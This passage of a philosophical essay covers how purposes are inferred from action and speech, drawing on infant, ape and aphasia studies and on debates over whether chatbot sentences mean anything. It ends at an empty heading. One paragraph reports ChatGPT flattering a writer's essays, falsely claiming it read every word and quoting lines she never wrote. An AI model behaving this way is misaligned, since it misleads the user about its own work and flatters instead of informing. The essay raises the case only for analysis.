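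1. Taken literally, "brass" fits the brass clock and the brass lamp equally well, so each has a probability of ½. "Lamp" would have picked out the lamp for certain.
2. A dealer chooses words in proportion to how well they would pick out what he wants. If he wants the lamp, he says "lamp" with probability ⅔ and "brass" with probability ⅓. If he wants the brass clock, "brass" and "clock" are equally good, so he says "brass" with probability ½.
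3. If the dealer was equally likely to want any of the lots, Bayes' rule gives the brass clock a probability of ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓), or 0.6, and the lamp 0.4.

The porter thus infers more than the word literally means, much as Grice's hearer does when someone mentions thin ice. The last inference is inverse planning again, applied to a word instead of a step to the left.

But the first step takes for granted which words are true of which lots. Without this assumption, the porter has no reason to connect "brass" with one lot more than another, and hearing the word doesn't change his probabilities. This helps the linguistic side, because the model starts from the word meanings that Grice ultimately hoped to explain.

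Some researchers have replied with models in which the meanings develop too. In 2009, Argiento and colleagues studied a version of Lewis's lantern game in which the players learn by simple reinforcement. The sexton and Revere begin by acting at random, and whenever a warning turns out to be correct, each becomes more likely to repeat what he did. If the British are equally likely to come by land or by sea, the players converge on a perfect signalling system with probability 1. If one route is much more likely than the other, they can get stuck in a pattern where Revere always warns of the more likely route.

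This shows that a signalling convention can begin without an earlier language. But it is odd support for Grice, because the players need no beliefs about each other and no intentions to communicate. The model in *From Partners to Populations* (2023), by Robert Hawkins and colleagues, is closer to Grice's account. Its speakers and hearers are unsure what words mean to each other, and revise their guesses as they go. This helps to explain why people who repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other begin with long descriptions and end with a word or two. But each speaker in the model already assumes that his partner connects words with things in some regular way, and the people in such experiments already share a language, so the model explains how conventions change better than it explains how they first arise.

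If speech is a choice made for a purpose, a speaker's wording is still an imperfect guide to that purpose. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who wants to reach Terminal B quickly. She may ask for the fastest way there, ask about shortcuts, or ask how to get to the gate for flight 718, all for the same purpose.

Kunievsky and Evans, in their own test of requests to a language model, identify an intention with the pattern of answers it aims to produce. Oddly, this means that asking whether a fair coin will land heads counts as the same intention as asking whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive, if both are answered with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The definition suits a test of consistency, but people who ask these questions want to know different things, and we have to mention the coin or the number, not just the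 answer, to say what those things are.

### Rabbits and liars

Davidson adapted his imaginary linguist from Quine, who argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even a complete record of what people are disposed to say would not settle what they mean. A rabbit runs past and a villager says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. To decide between these, she can point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But to ask this she has to translate the villagers' word for "same", and she could translate it as "belongs to the same rabbit as". With enough adjustments elsewhere, each translation of "gavagai" fits everything the villagers say.

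The adjustments resemble the trade-off between planner and reward, where a change in one unknown makes up for a change in the other, but the practical stakes are very different. The same stew will satisfy someone who wants a rabbit for dinner and someone who wants a full set of undetached rabbit parts, but a helper who brings the clock to a woman who wants to avoid it has made a serious mistake. Quine also held that there was no fact about which translation was right, so the villagers had no hidden meaning for the linguist to miss. If he was right, speech leaves the linguist uncertain, but not because there is something she doesn't know.

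A liar does hide what he wants. Suppose a dealer at the viewing says, "I've only come for the chair," and the onlooker had thought him equally likely to want the chair or the clock. Suppose also that dealers who want the chair always say so, and that one in ten of those who want the clock pretends to want the chair. The probability that he wants the chair then rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If six in ten of those who want the clock pretend, it rises only to about 0.63, and if all of them do, it stays at 0.5. The onlooker understands every word in each case, but she also needs to know how often people in his position lie, and she can't learn that from his sentence.

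The liar is also perfectly rational, so the onlooker cannot expose him by assuming that people choose sensible means. It is better to watch what the liar does when the clock comes up for sale. He could disguise this too, by bidding for a chair he does not want, but he might then have to pay for it. Actions are often a useful check on words because people lose more by faking them.

### What asking adds

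An agent's words can distinguish between purposes that produce the same behaviour. A woman who walks to the clock may want it for its mechanism, for its case, or because she thinks it was her grandmother's, and her walk may look the same in each case. If she says why she wants it, she gives the onlooker a hypothesis that the onlooker might never have thought of. In the maze experiments, the researchers had to supply the list of possible goals, but in ordinary life people often state their own goals, as the running friend does when she shouts that she is late for her train.

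Asking an agent a question can also partly replace observing him in a second environment. To find out whether the man on the number 9 wants to get to his office or to ride the bus, a silent observer has to wait for the company to change the route, and then make sure that he has noticed. Someone who shares his language can ask what he would do if the bus stopped going there. By describing the change, she also makes him aware of it, so he cannot answer from an out-of-date belief about the route. She can also ask about situations that will never arise, such as whether the woman would still want the clock if it turned out to be a copy.

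The agent may wrongly predict what he would do, or lie, so the observer has to judge his answer partly by what else she has seen him do. She can know many of his purposes without his saying anything, as long as she is entitled to assume that he is broadly sensible and knows his surroundings. When he speaks, she can know more of them and in finer detail, but she then also relies on his sincerity and on having understood him.

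## Infants, apes and people without language

The people in the maze experiments could talk, although the alien they watched said nothing. Psychologists have also studied observers who cannot talk: infants, apes, and adults who have lost a language or never had one. Their experiments bear on whether a creature without language has purposes and, separately, on whether it can tell what purposes others have. A cat that stalks a bird presumably wants the bird, but it may have no idea that the bird wants anything. Similarly, infants who fail to recognize an adult's goal may still have goals of their own.

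### A reach and a detour

In 1998 the American psychologist Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants of six and nine months a hand reaching for one of two toys. Once they lost interest, she swapped the toys. The infants then looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the original toy. Apparently they had seen the reach as aimed at a toy and not at a place. The effect did not appear when a rod instead of a hand touched the toy. The review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* mentions later versions that found the effect at five months, and others in which infants looked in advance at the toy they expected the hand to take.

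Three years before Woodward, György Gergely and colleagues asked whether infants expect an agent to take a sensible route, in a paper titled, after Dennett, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large one. The researchers then took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its old jump than when it went straight to the large one, which it had never done before. A comparison group, who had first seen the same jump with the barrier out of the way, did not look longer at the jump afterwards, so the first group was not just expecting circles to move in straight lines.

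Infants can also attribute a goal to an agent that has only one object available, if it takes a sensible detour to reach it. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* points out that infants who have seen a hand take the only toy on a table typically do not expect it to keep to that toy when a second one appears. But in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012), Hernik and Southgate showed infants an agent that went round a wall to reach a single object, and these infants did expect it to keep to that object. The comparison group saw the agent take the same path with no wall, which gave no clue to the path's purpose. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) adds that infants recognise a goal more easily if a hand gets the same result by several routes. Bennett relied on the same kind of evidence when he asked whether an animal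 wants to escape from leopards or merely reacts to a smell.

All of this evidence depends on how long infants look. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that a long look may express surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that experiments rarely distinguish between these. The comparison groups make some simple explanations unlikely. They show that infants treat a useful detour differently from a useless one, but not that infants think of the circle as wanting anything.

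### Copying adults

Andrew Meltzoff (1995) had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something with a toy, such as pull a small dumbbell apart. When he gave them the toy, they completed the act about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. They were much less likely to complete it if a mechanical device had made the unsuccessful movements. Meltzoff concluded that the infants understood what the adult was trying to do. But a failed attempt also draws attention to the parts of the toy that matter. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) found that infants could do about as well after seeing the relevant parts placed close together, without seeing a failed attempt.

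Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király published a more famous experiment in 2002. Infants of 14 months saw a woman lean forward and switch on a light with her forehead. For one group, her hands lay free on the table, while for the other she was holding a cloth around herself as if she were cold. Of the first group, 69 per cent copied the head touch, compared with 21 per cent of the second. *What’s Special about Human Imitation?* explains the usual interpretation, that infants consider both the woman's goal and what prevents her from reaching it in the ordinary way. On this view, if her hands are free, infants infer that she must have some reason to use her head, so they copy her. If her hands are busy, they can ignore the head touch and use their own hands.

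Other researchers have challenged this interpretation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the cloth distracted infants from the woman's head touch. They changed how noticeable the surroundings were in each condition and got the opposite result. Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed that infants copy the head touch when they can take up the woman's posture. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that the results of Paulus and colleagues have other explanations. Infants in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) copied the head touch from memory but gave no sign of reasoning about why the adult had used her head.

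The head touch is therefore weak evidence that infants understand an adult's reasons, but better evidence about the infants' own purposes. Infants who used their hands had seen one way to switch on the light and chose another, which suggests that they wanted the light on, whatever they thought the woman was doing.

### Larger studies

Many experiments on infants are run in a single laboratory with few participants. ManyBabies, a consortium founded in 2015, repeats such experiments across many laboratories. In one project, 37 laboratories used a method that had earlier shown infants preferring a character who helps another to one who hinders it. McMillan and colleagues report that the new results did not support the earlier finding, and that they cannot tell whether the phenomenon, the method or something like the pandemic was responsible. A preference for helpers would have been evidence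 that infants recognise what the character being helped is trying to do, but the lack of a preference is less informative because infants may recognise who is helping without caring about it.

To predict what someone will do, we often need to know what she believes as well as what she wants. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) describes a standard test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and while she is away Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. Children usually pass at about four, by which time they have been talking for years.

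In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy where it really was than where she had left it. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the resulting dispute over whether infants were tracking her belief or something simpler. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds look in advance at the place where a mistaken person will search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to repeat this result with 48 children and again with 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with help from two of the original researchers. Only about half the toddlers looked at the right place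 even when they did not need to consider anyone's belief. The method therefore failed, and the result provides little evidence about what toddlers understand.

ManyBabies then asked an easier question, whether toddlers distinguish a person who knows where something is from one who does not. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports clear evidence from eye movements that the 703 adults tested made this distinction. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it. The evidence that very young children recognise goals is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they track what people know or believe.

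### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees clearly do things to get what they want, so researchers have mostly asked whether they know what others want. Josep Call and colleagues (2004) had a person pass food to chimpanzees through a hole in a panel and sometimes fail to deliver it. In some trials he was unwilling, and teased the chimpanzee by holding out the food and pulling it back. In others he was unable, for example because he kept dropping it. The chimpanzees got nothing either way, but they made more fuss and left sooner when he was unwilling. They seem to have noticed whether he was trying to give them the food. But teasing and fumbling also look different, and chimpanzees who have spent years around people may have learned what usually follows each.

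Chimpanzees can also use what they know a rival has seen. In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022), Michael Tomasello describes a game with three buckets, two of which contain food. Both animals see food go into one bucket, and only the subject sees food go into the other. If the rival has already chosen, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoids the bucket that the rival knew about.

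Krupenye and colleagues (2016) tested apes on false beliefs by showing them films. In one, a person in an ape costume hides in a haystack, then leaves while the man chasing him is away. When the man returned, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen the intruder. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that the method came from work on infants. This has become a weakness, because the method later failed with toddlers. However, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on eye movements. Their apes could help a person who was struggling with a box, and as a group they acted differently depending on whether he had a true or a false belief about where an object was.

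Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes also tell people things they don't know. They studied three male bonobos, including Kanzi, who had learned to communicate with printed symbols. Each bonobo watched someone hide food under one of three cups while a partner sat opposite, behind a barrier. In some trials the barrier had a window through which the partner could see the hiding. The partner then waited ten seconds and asked aloud where the food was, whether or not he knew. If he could find it, the bonobo got the food. Over 24 trials of each kind, the bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and sooner when the partner had not seen the hiding. The odds that they would point were less than a third as high when he had seen it.

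In Michigan Public (2025), Catherine Crockford called the study a valuable contribution. She would have liked more animals, and said that at least two of the three showed the effect. She and her colleagues had earlier found that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when their companions have not noticed it.

Two replies question what the bonobos understood. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) suggests that the bonobos might simply have learned when pointing helps them get food. In the training sessions, an informed partner had uncovered the food for them without their pointing. In the ignorance trials, a partner who had to guess would find it only a third of the time. Tauzin adds that in experiments without such practice, human infants adapted their pointing to what an adult did not know, while apes did not.

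Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, make the subtler objection that the bonobos may have had no view about their partner's knowledge in the trials where they pointed. If you were chained in a dungeon and saw a stranger pass the window, you would bang on the glass and point to the key outside, even if you had no idea whether he knew about it. To test this, Royka and Santos suggest finding out whether bonobos predict what an ignorant person will do. They might expect him to look for information, or be surprised if he guesses correctly at once among 50 hiding places.

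These objections concern what bonobos know about their partner's mind. Both presuppose that the bonobos' own purpose was to get the food.

### Adults without grammar or without a language

People with aphasia have lost some or all of their language through brain damage. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) tested a man with severe aphasia who could no longer put sentences together or reliably understand them, but he still passed tests that required him to recognise other people's false beliefs. In *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning*, Ian Apperly and colleagues describe another patient, PH, who had trouble with clauses that report a belief, such as "that the marble is in the basket". He still scored almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tests and on a non-verbal test about what one person thinks another believes.

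However, patients who have lost grammar may keep other language abilities. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) points out that such patients can often still match words to pictures, and may still talk to themselves silently. Reasoning is worse in patients who cannot do even this. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (2025) studied 14 people whose grammar was deteriorating because of disease. They did worse than healthy people on a false-belief test that used silent videos, and their ability to repeat complex sentences was the best predictor of their scores. But a progressive disease can damage several abilities at once. One patient such as PH, whose false-belief reasoning is intact despite impaired grammar, is better evidence that the two abilities are separable than any number of patients who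 have lost both.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, add evidence from brain imaging. The areas that respond when people speak, read or listen are largely inactive when they do arithmetic, reason logically or consider what someone else is thinking. Fedorenko et al. conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language in adults. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He calls this view a conjecture and argues for it from aesthetics and linguistic theory, so he does not explain how patients such as PH do so well.

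A more serious limitation is that these patients had learned a language before losing it, and the healthy adults in the scanner had also learned one. Language may be needed to acquire certain abilities but not to keep them. Deaf people who grow up without access to sign language provide better evidence. Fedorenko and colleagues say that these people can still learn mathematics and understand chains of causes, though the deprivation harms them and some kinds of reasoning develop late.

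The strongest evidence that language matters comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children at new schools created a sign language from the late 1970s. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared adults who had learned an early, limited form of it with younger people who had learned a fuller one. In the test, as Scientific American describes it, participants saw a series of pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one left, and the other moved it. They then chose a picture of the boy who had left looking in either the old place or the new one. The adults used few signs for mental states and generally chose wrongly, despite having had more years to observe people. Some of them learned more of the language over the next two years and also improved on the test. The Transmitter reports a close connection between performance and verbs such as "think"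 and "know".

Experience of people was evidently not enough. But those who learn new signs also have new conversations, so the study cannot separate the effect of having a word for thinking from the effect of seeing people discuss what others think. Similarly, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, found that deaf adults who had gone at least 25 years with little or no exposure to language could work out what another person sees but had difficulty with false beliefs. However, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that some hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling also failed.

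Someone can fail a false-belief test and still understand purposes. A person who chooses the wrong picture still expects the boy to look for his toy, and is mistaken only about where he will look. These studies suggest that language helps people recognise that others have false beliefs, but nothing in them suggests that the deaf adults lacked purposes of their own. Researchers disagree about how language helps. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) argues that deaf children need language to develop the ability to recognise false beliefs, because those whose language is delayed fail even tests that use very few words. *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* proposes that infants have the concept of belief early, and that social experience makes them better at using it.

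### Being addressed

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argue that infants expect adults to teach them, and they call this natural pedagogy. As *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) explains, three signals show an infant that someone is addressing it: eye contact, the special tone adults use with babies, and responding in turn to what the baby does. The infant then treats what follows as worth learning.

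According to *Social cognition*, infants quickly learned to switch on a light with their heads if the adult demonstrating it first made eye contact with them, but hardly any did so if she had not. The movement and its result were the same, so communication apparently changed what the infants took the action to show. They may have treated it as the way to use this kind of lamp when she made eye contact, and as her own odd behaviour when she did not.

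Eye contact may work simply by getting an infant's attention. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds followed a woman's gaze to an object if she first looked into their eyes or if she looked down and shivered, but not if she only looked down. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) argues that the evidence for natural pedagogy is unsound. The shivering experiment weakens the claim that infants follow a gaze only when they are addressed, though it does not show that they learn the same thing from a shiver as from a greeting.

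Tomasello's broader theory, which he calls shared intentionality, is that apes understand others' goals but only humans readily form goals and attend to things together, and that this makes human communication possible. In an experiment by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), an adult stopped in the middle of a game. Children of 18 and 24 months tried to get him to start again, and young chimpanzees did not. This fits Schmid's proposal that people can share goals before they share a language. The 2023 review of comparative and developmental research disputes several of Tomasello's contrasts. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* (2021) looked for commitment in how chimpanzees and bonobos begin and end activities such as grooming, and found that they often exchange looks or gestures before doing either.

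Both theories give communication an important role very early in life, but neither makes it depend on language. An infant who has not yet spoken can notice that someone is addressing it.

### What the theorists could reply

Weber never required language for action. He allowed that we understand some animal behaviour, although he thought we had poor means of finding out what sense an animal gives to it. The detour experiments would fit his view, since they suggest that observers compare conduct with a sensible choice of means long before they can describe it. But they don't solve his problem about sense, because an infant may see what the circle is going for even though the circle gives no sense to its movement.

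Bennett complained in 1983 that there was little good evidence of beliefs and intentions in animals, and he would find more now. The bonobo that points for an ignorant partner resembles his tribesman who mimes a falling coconut. But Grice also required a speaker to intend that the hearer recognise his intention. Townrow and Krupenye leave open whether the bonobos wanted to change their partner's mind or only his behaviour, and their experiment does not test whether the bonobos cared that he recognised what they wanted. Natural pedagogy does not show that infants recognise a speaker's intentions, because an infant can respond to being addressed without reasoning about anyone's intentions if eye contact works like a simple code, as *Meaning as mentalization* suggests it can. *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants* (2018) argues for the more Gricean view that infants infer what a speaker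 wants to convey.

The head touch after eye contact is the most useful result for Winch. An infant who copies an inefficient method because someone has shown it seems to be learning how something is done, which is a step towards following a rule. This helps to explain how children enter human practices. It does not show that all meaningful behaviour follows rules, as Winch claims, because an infant's reaching for a toy is meaningful but follows no rule.

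Habermas always treated purposive activity as elementary, so purposes without speech are not a problem for his account. He could also welcome the evidence that infants respond differently to someone who addresses them. But infants cannot accept or reject a claim for reasons, which is what he means by reaching understanding. Their communication is therefore either something less than this or a preparation for it. If it is a preparation, he would have to explain how children later come to accept or reject claims for reasons.

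Dennett's position predicts that we will understand infants and apes as agents whenever doing so improves our predictions. He can also use the objection about ignorance. As Tauzin recalls, Dennett insisted in 1978 that tests of whether animals understand minds must be new to the animals, so that they cannot rely on what earned a reward before. On his view, the difference between a bonobo that thinks its partner is ignorant and one that has no opinion must show in what the bonobo would do next. The test with 50 hiding places would check for this difference.

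Davidson can accept many of these results. He never denied that it is convenient to explain an animal's behaviour by giving it beliefs. He could add that the patients with aphasia once had a language, and that he would expect people to understand false beliefs better once they could talk about them. Experiments on how apes change their minds are harder to reconcile with his view, because he held that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief may be mistaken, and that it can learn this only through language.

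Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about which container held food. The chimpanzees kept their first choice if the new evidence was weaker than the old, and changed it if the new evidence was stronger. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes another experiment, in which the chimpanzees heard something rattle in a box and took it for food. When the experimenter pulled out a stone, they switched to the other box. They were less likely to switch if he pulled out a leaf, which could not have made the noise, according to a conference abstract at ESPP (2026).

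The chimpanzees clearly did more than react to the latest event. Schleihauf and her colleagues conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. But a chimpanzee could behave the same way by thinking only about the boxes. If a stone made the noise, there is less reason to expect food in that box, and the chimpanzee could work this out without thinking that it had been mistaken.

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) reports evidence closer to what Davidson demanded. Chimpanzees chose one of two cups, and the researchers then offered them a smaller but certain reward in its place. The chimpanzees accepted it more often if they had not seen where the food went. They seem sensitive to the risk of being wrong, though again they might be judging how likely the cup is to contain food rather than how reliable their own belief is.

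So Davidson can still say that nobody has shown a chimpanzee thinking about a belief as a belief. But this defence makes it harder to accept his first premise, that having a belief requires having the concept of belief. The more a chimpanzee can do with evidence while thinking only about boxes, the less reason there is to say that it needs that concept to believe something about a box.

Davidson's idea that we learn about error from other people is better supported. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) had participants try to choose the larger of two rewards seen through windows, some of which had lenses that changed the reward's apparent size. According to the summary in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, apes and five-year-olds looked into the boxes again before deciding when a second view contradicted the first,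 but three-year-olds did not. When a partner pointed to the other box, children of both ages looked again, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. Children may therefore learn from disagreement that they could be wrong before they learn it from what they see, much as Davidson imagined. Chimpanzees appear to learn some of this without relying on disagreement.

Malcolm's dog may not do as well. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tested 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children with two informants, one of whom reliably indicated where a reward was. All three groups responded to signs of unreliability, but none selectively doubted the unreliable informant. If failing this test meant having no beliefs, the two-year-olds would have none either, though many of them can already say what they want.

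## Whether chatbots' sentences have meaning and whether chatbots understand ours

Chatbots produce fluent sentences, but it is hard to say whether they want or intend anything. This makes them a good test of the third question, whether intentions explain linguistic meaning. If a sentence means something only because someone intends something by it, and nobody intended anything by a chatbot's sentence, then the sentence seems to mean nothing, however sensible it looks.

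A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The model's makers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these models to deep disagreements about language and cognition. The dispute about meaning goes back to Grice.

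### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it produces the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić use this example to introduce three claims:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Each claim is plausible, but at least one must be false.

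Most users assume that chatbots' sentences mean something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose some essays to send to a literary agent. It praised each piece she linked to. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had not written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call this reply false only if it means something, since a meaningless string of letters is neither true nor false. Engineers who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" its sources also assume that its sentences are about those sources.

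The claim that meaning requires communicative intentions comes from Grice and the philosophers who followed him. Some of them apply it even to single words. If someone writes that he noticed a weird racket in the closet, he may be writing about a noise or a tennis racket. According to the American philosopher David Kaplan, which word he has written depends on which one he intended.

The argument that chatbots lack such intentions is based on how they work. A person who wants to tell you something looks for words to convey that message, but a chatbot is trained to produce text that raters like. This training does not guarantee that it will favour texts that convey one message over texts that convey another. It might favour answers that begin with "Yes". A speaker with a communicative intention is also trying to affect a particular hearer's mind, but the ratings come from people other than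 the current user, so they do not track what that user believes.

### If the sentences mean nothing

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender and colleagues argued that readers cannot help treating fluent text as somebody's attempt to tell them something. They added that if nobody meant anything by the text, the meaning readers find in it is an illusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye develop this view in detail in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025).

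Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to be talking about one. They think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even though her hearers have good reason to interpret her differently.

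They extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. Something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions, and they think her beliefs and intentions do. She need not be aware of them. It is enough that a thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

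They deny that anything similar happens in a language model. The model receives text as a series of numbers, each standing for a short string of characters, and "bat" gets the same number whatever it means. The same kind of program can work on data about proteins or brain scans. They argue that if the model has any beliefs, these are about which numbers tend to appear together.

The point about "bat" is true only of the model's input. The model then adjusts its representation of each word to the words around it. As Stone and Stojnić explain, "racket" near "tennis" ends up with a different representation from "racket" near "banging", and there is strong evidence that models distinguish quite fine shades of meaning in this way. This does not show that a model intends anything, but it removes one reason for thinking that nothing inside it favours one meaning over the other.

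If chatbots' sentences are meaningless, we need to explain why we learn so much from them. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like Sita's sentence, we could interpret it by pretending that an English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning. They think we treat chatbots' sentences in the same way, except that here the pretence often gives us true beliefs. They can therefore explain Guinzburg's complaint by saying that ChatGPT's reply was false within the pretence, much as a character in a play can tell a lie.

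If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can, a reader might take the answer to be about baseball bats. Intentionalists who deny that chatbots' sentences have meaning must say that this reader has not, strictly speaking, misunderstood the answer. That is hard to accept, because the reader has made a mistake, and it seems to be about what the sentence means.

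### Words with a history

Unlike the ant's trail, a chatbot's sentences are connected with earlier uses of English words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this connection may be enough for its words to refer to things. They imagine a student, Luke, who reads a single line wrongly crediting the mathematician Giuseppe Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved that, so Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he knows almost nothing about Peano and what he believes about him is true only of Gödel. The name Luke uses refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

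A language model also gets its words from people. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that a model need not have met Peano, or know much about him, for its use of "Peano" to refer to him. They do not claim to have proved that its words refer, because they are not sure that a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way Luke does.

Critics reply that a name's history of use is not enough unless the speaker intends to continue that use. The American philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention to use a name as others do must require very little, since few speakers could describe it, and that a model might have it too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that such a general intention does not determine which person named Muhammad a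 sentence is about. If the name referred to whoever it most often referred to in the training text, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin with the example of a photocopied page about Shakespeare. The copy refers to Shakespeare because someone meant something by the original, even though a photocopier has no intentions. But chatbots also produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these sentences can inherit their meaning, Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name picked at random from a collection of texts. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has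 ever thought it. Its words get their meaning from earlier uses, and its structure comes from the original sentence.

A program that picked every word at random could produce the same sentence only by a fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the result would not be a meaningful sentence. They think language models are closer to the program that swaps names. Language models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

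Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose sentences look exactly like ours but mean entirely different things. A model trained on that community's writing would be identical to one trained on ours, so they conclude that models cannot be responding to meaning. This argument seems to prove too much. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the stuff in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but the word refers to a different substance on each. If people who cannot tell the substances apart can use the same word for different things, two identical models could produce the same sentence with different meanings.

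### If chatbots have intentions

Lederman and Mahowald doubt that inherited meaning can explain everything chatbots do. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text.

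They consider whether the missing intention could come from the people who rate answers, the makers of the system, the user or the reader. The user may have wanted the name to refer to someone, for example, but the model could give the same answer if a random process had produced the request. They think the reader is the most promising candidate, but an account based on the reader has trouble explaining why the same words would mean nothing if the wind had written them in sand.

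A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think this is evidence of intentions for anyone who gives some credence to a view like Dennett's, on which a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They do not claim to have shown that it is right.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further, holding that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They reject the argument that it is "just autocomplete", because a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil but is not just that. They also deny that its mistakes show it has no mind, since children too give irrelevant answers and make things up.

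Both replies are fair, but they only remove objections. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has a mind will also doubt that anyone has observed it understanding a question. Cappelen and Dever want philosophers to stop modelling their theories of mind and meaning so closely on human beings. That may be necessary, but Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what it would be for ChatGPT to have a communicative intention.

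### Meaning without intention

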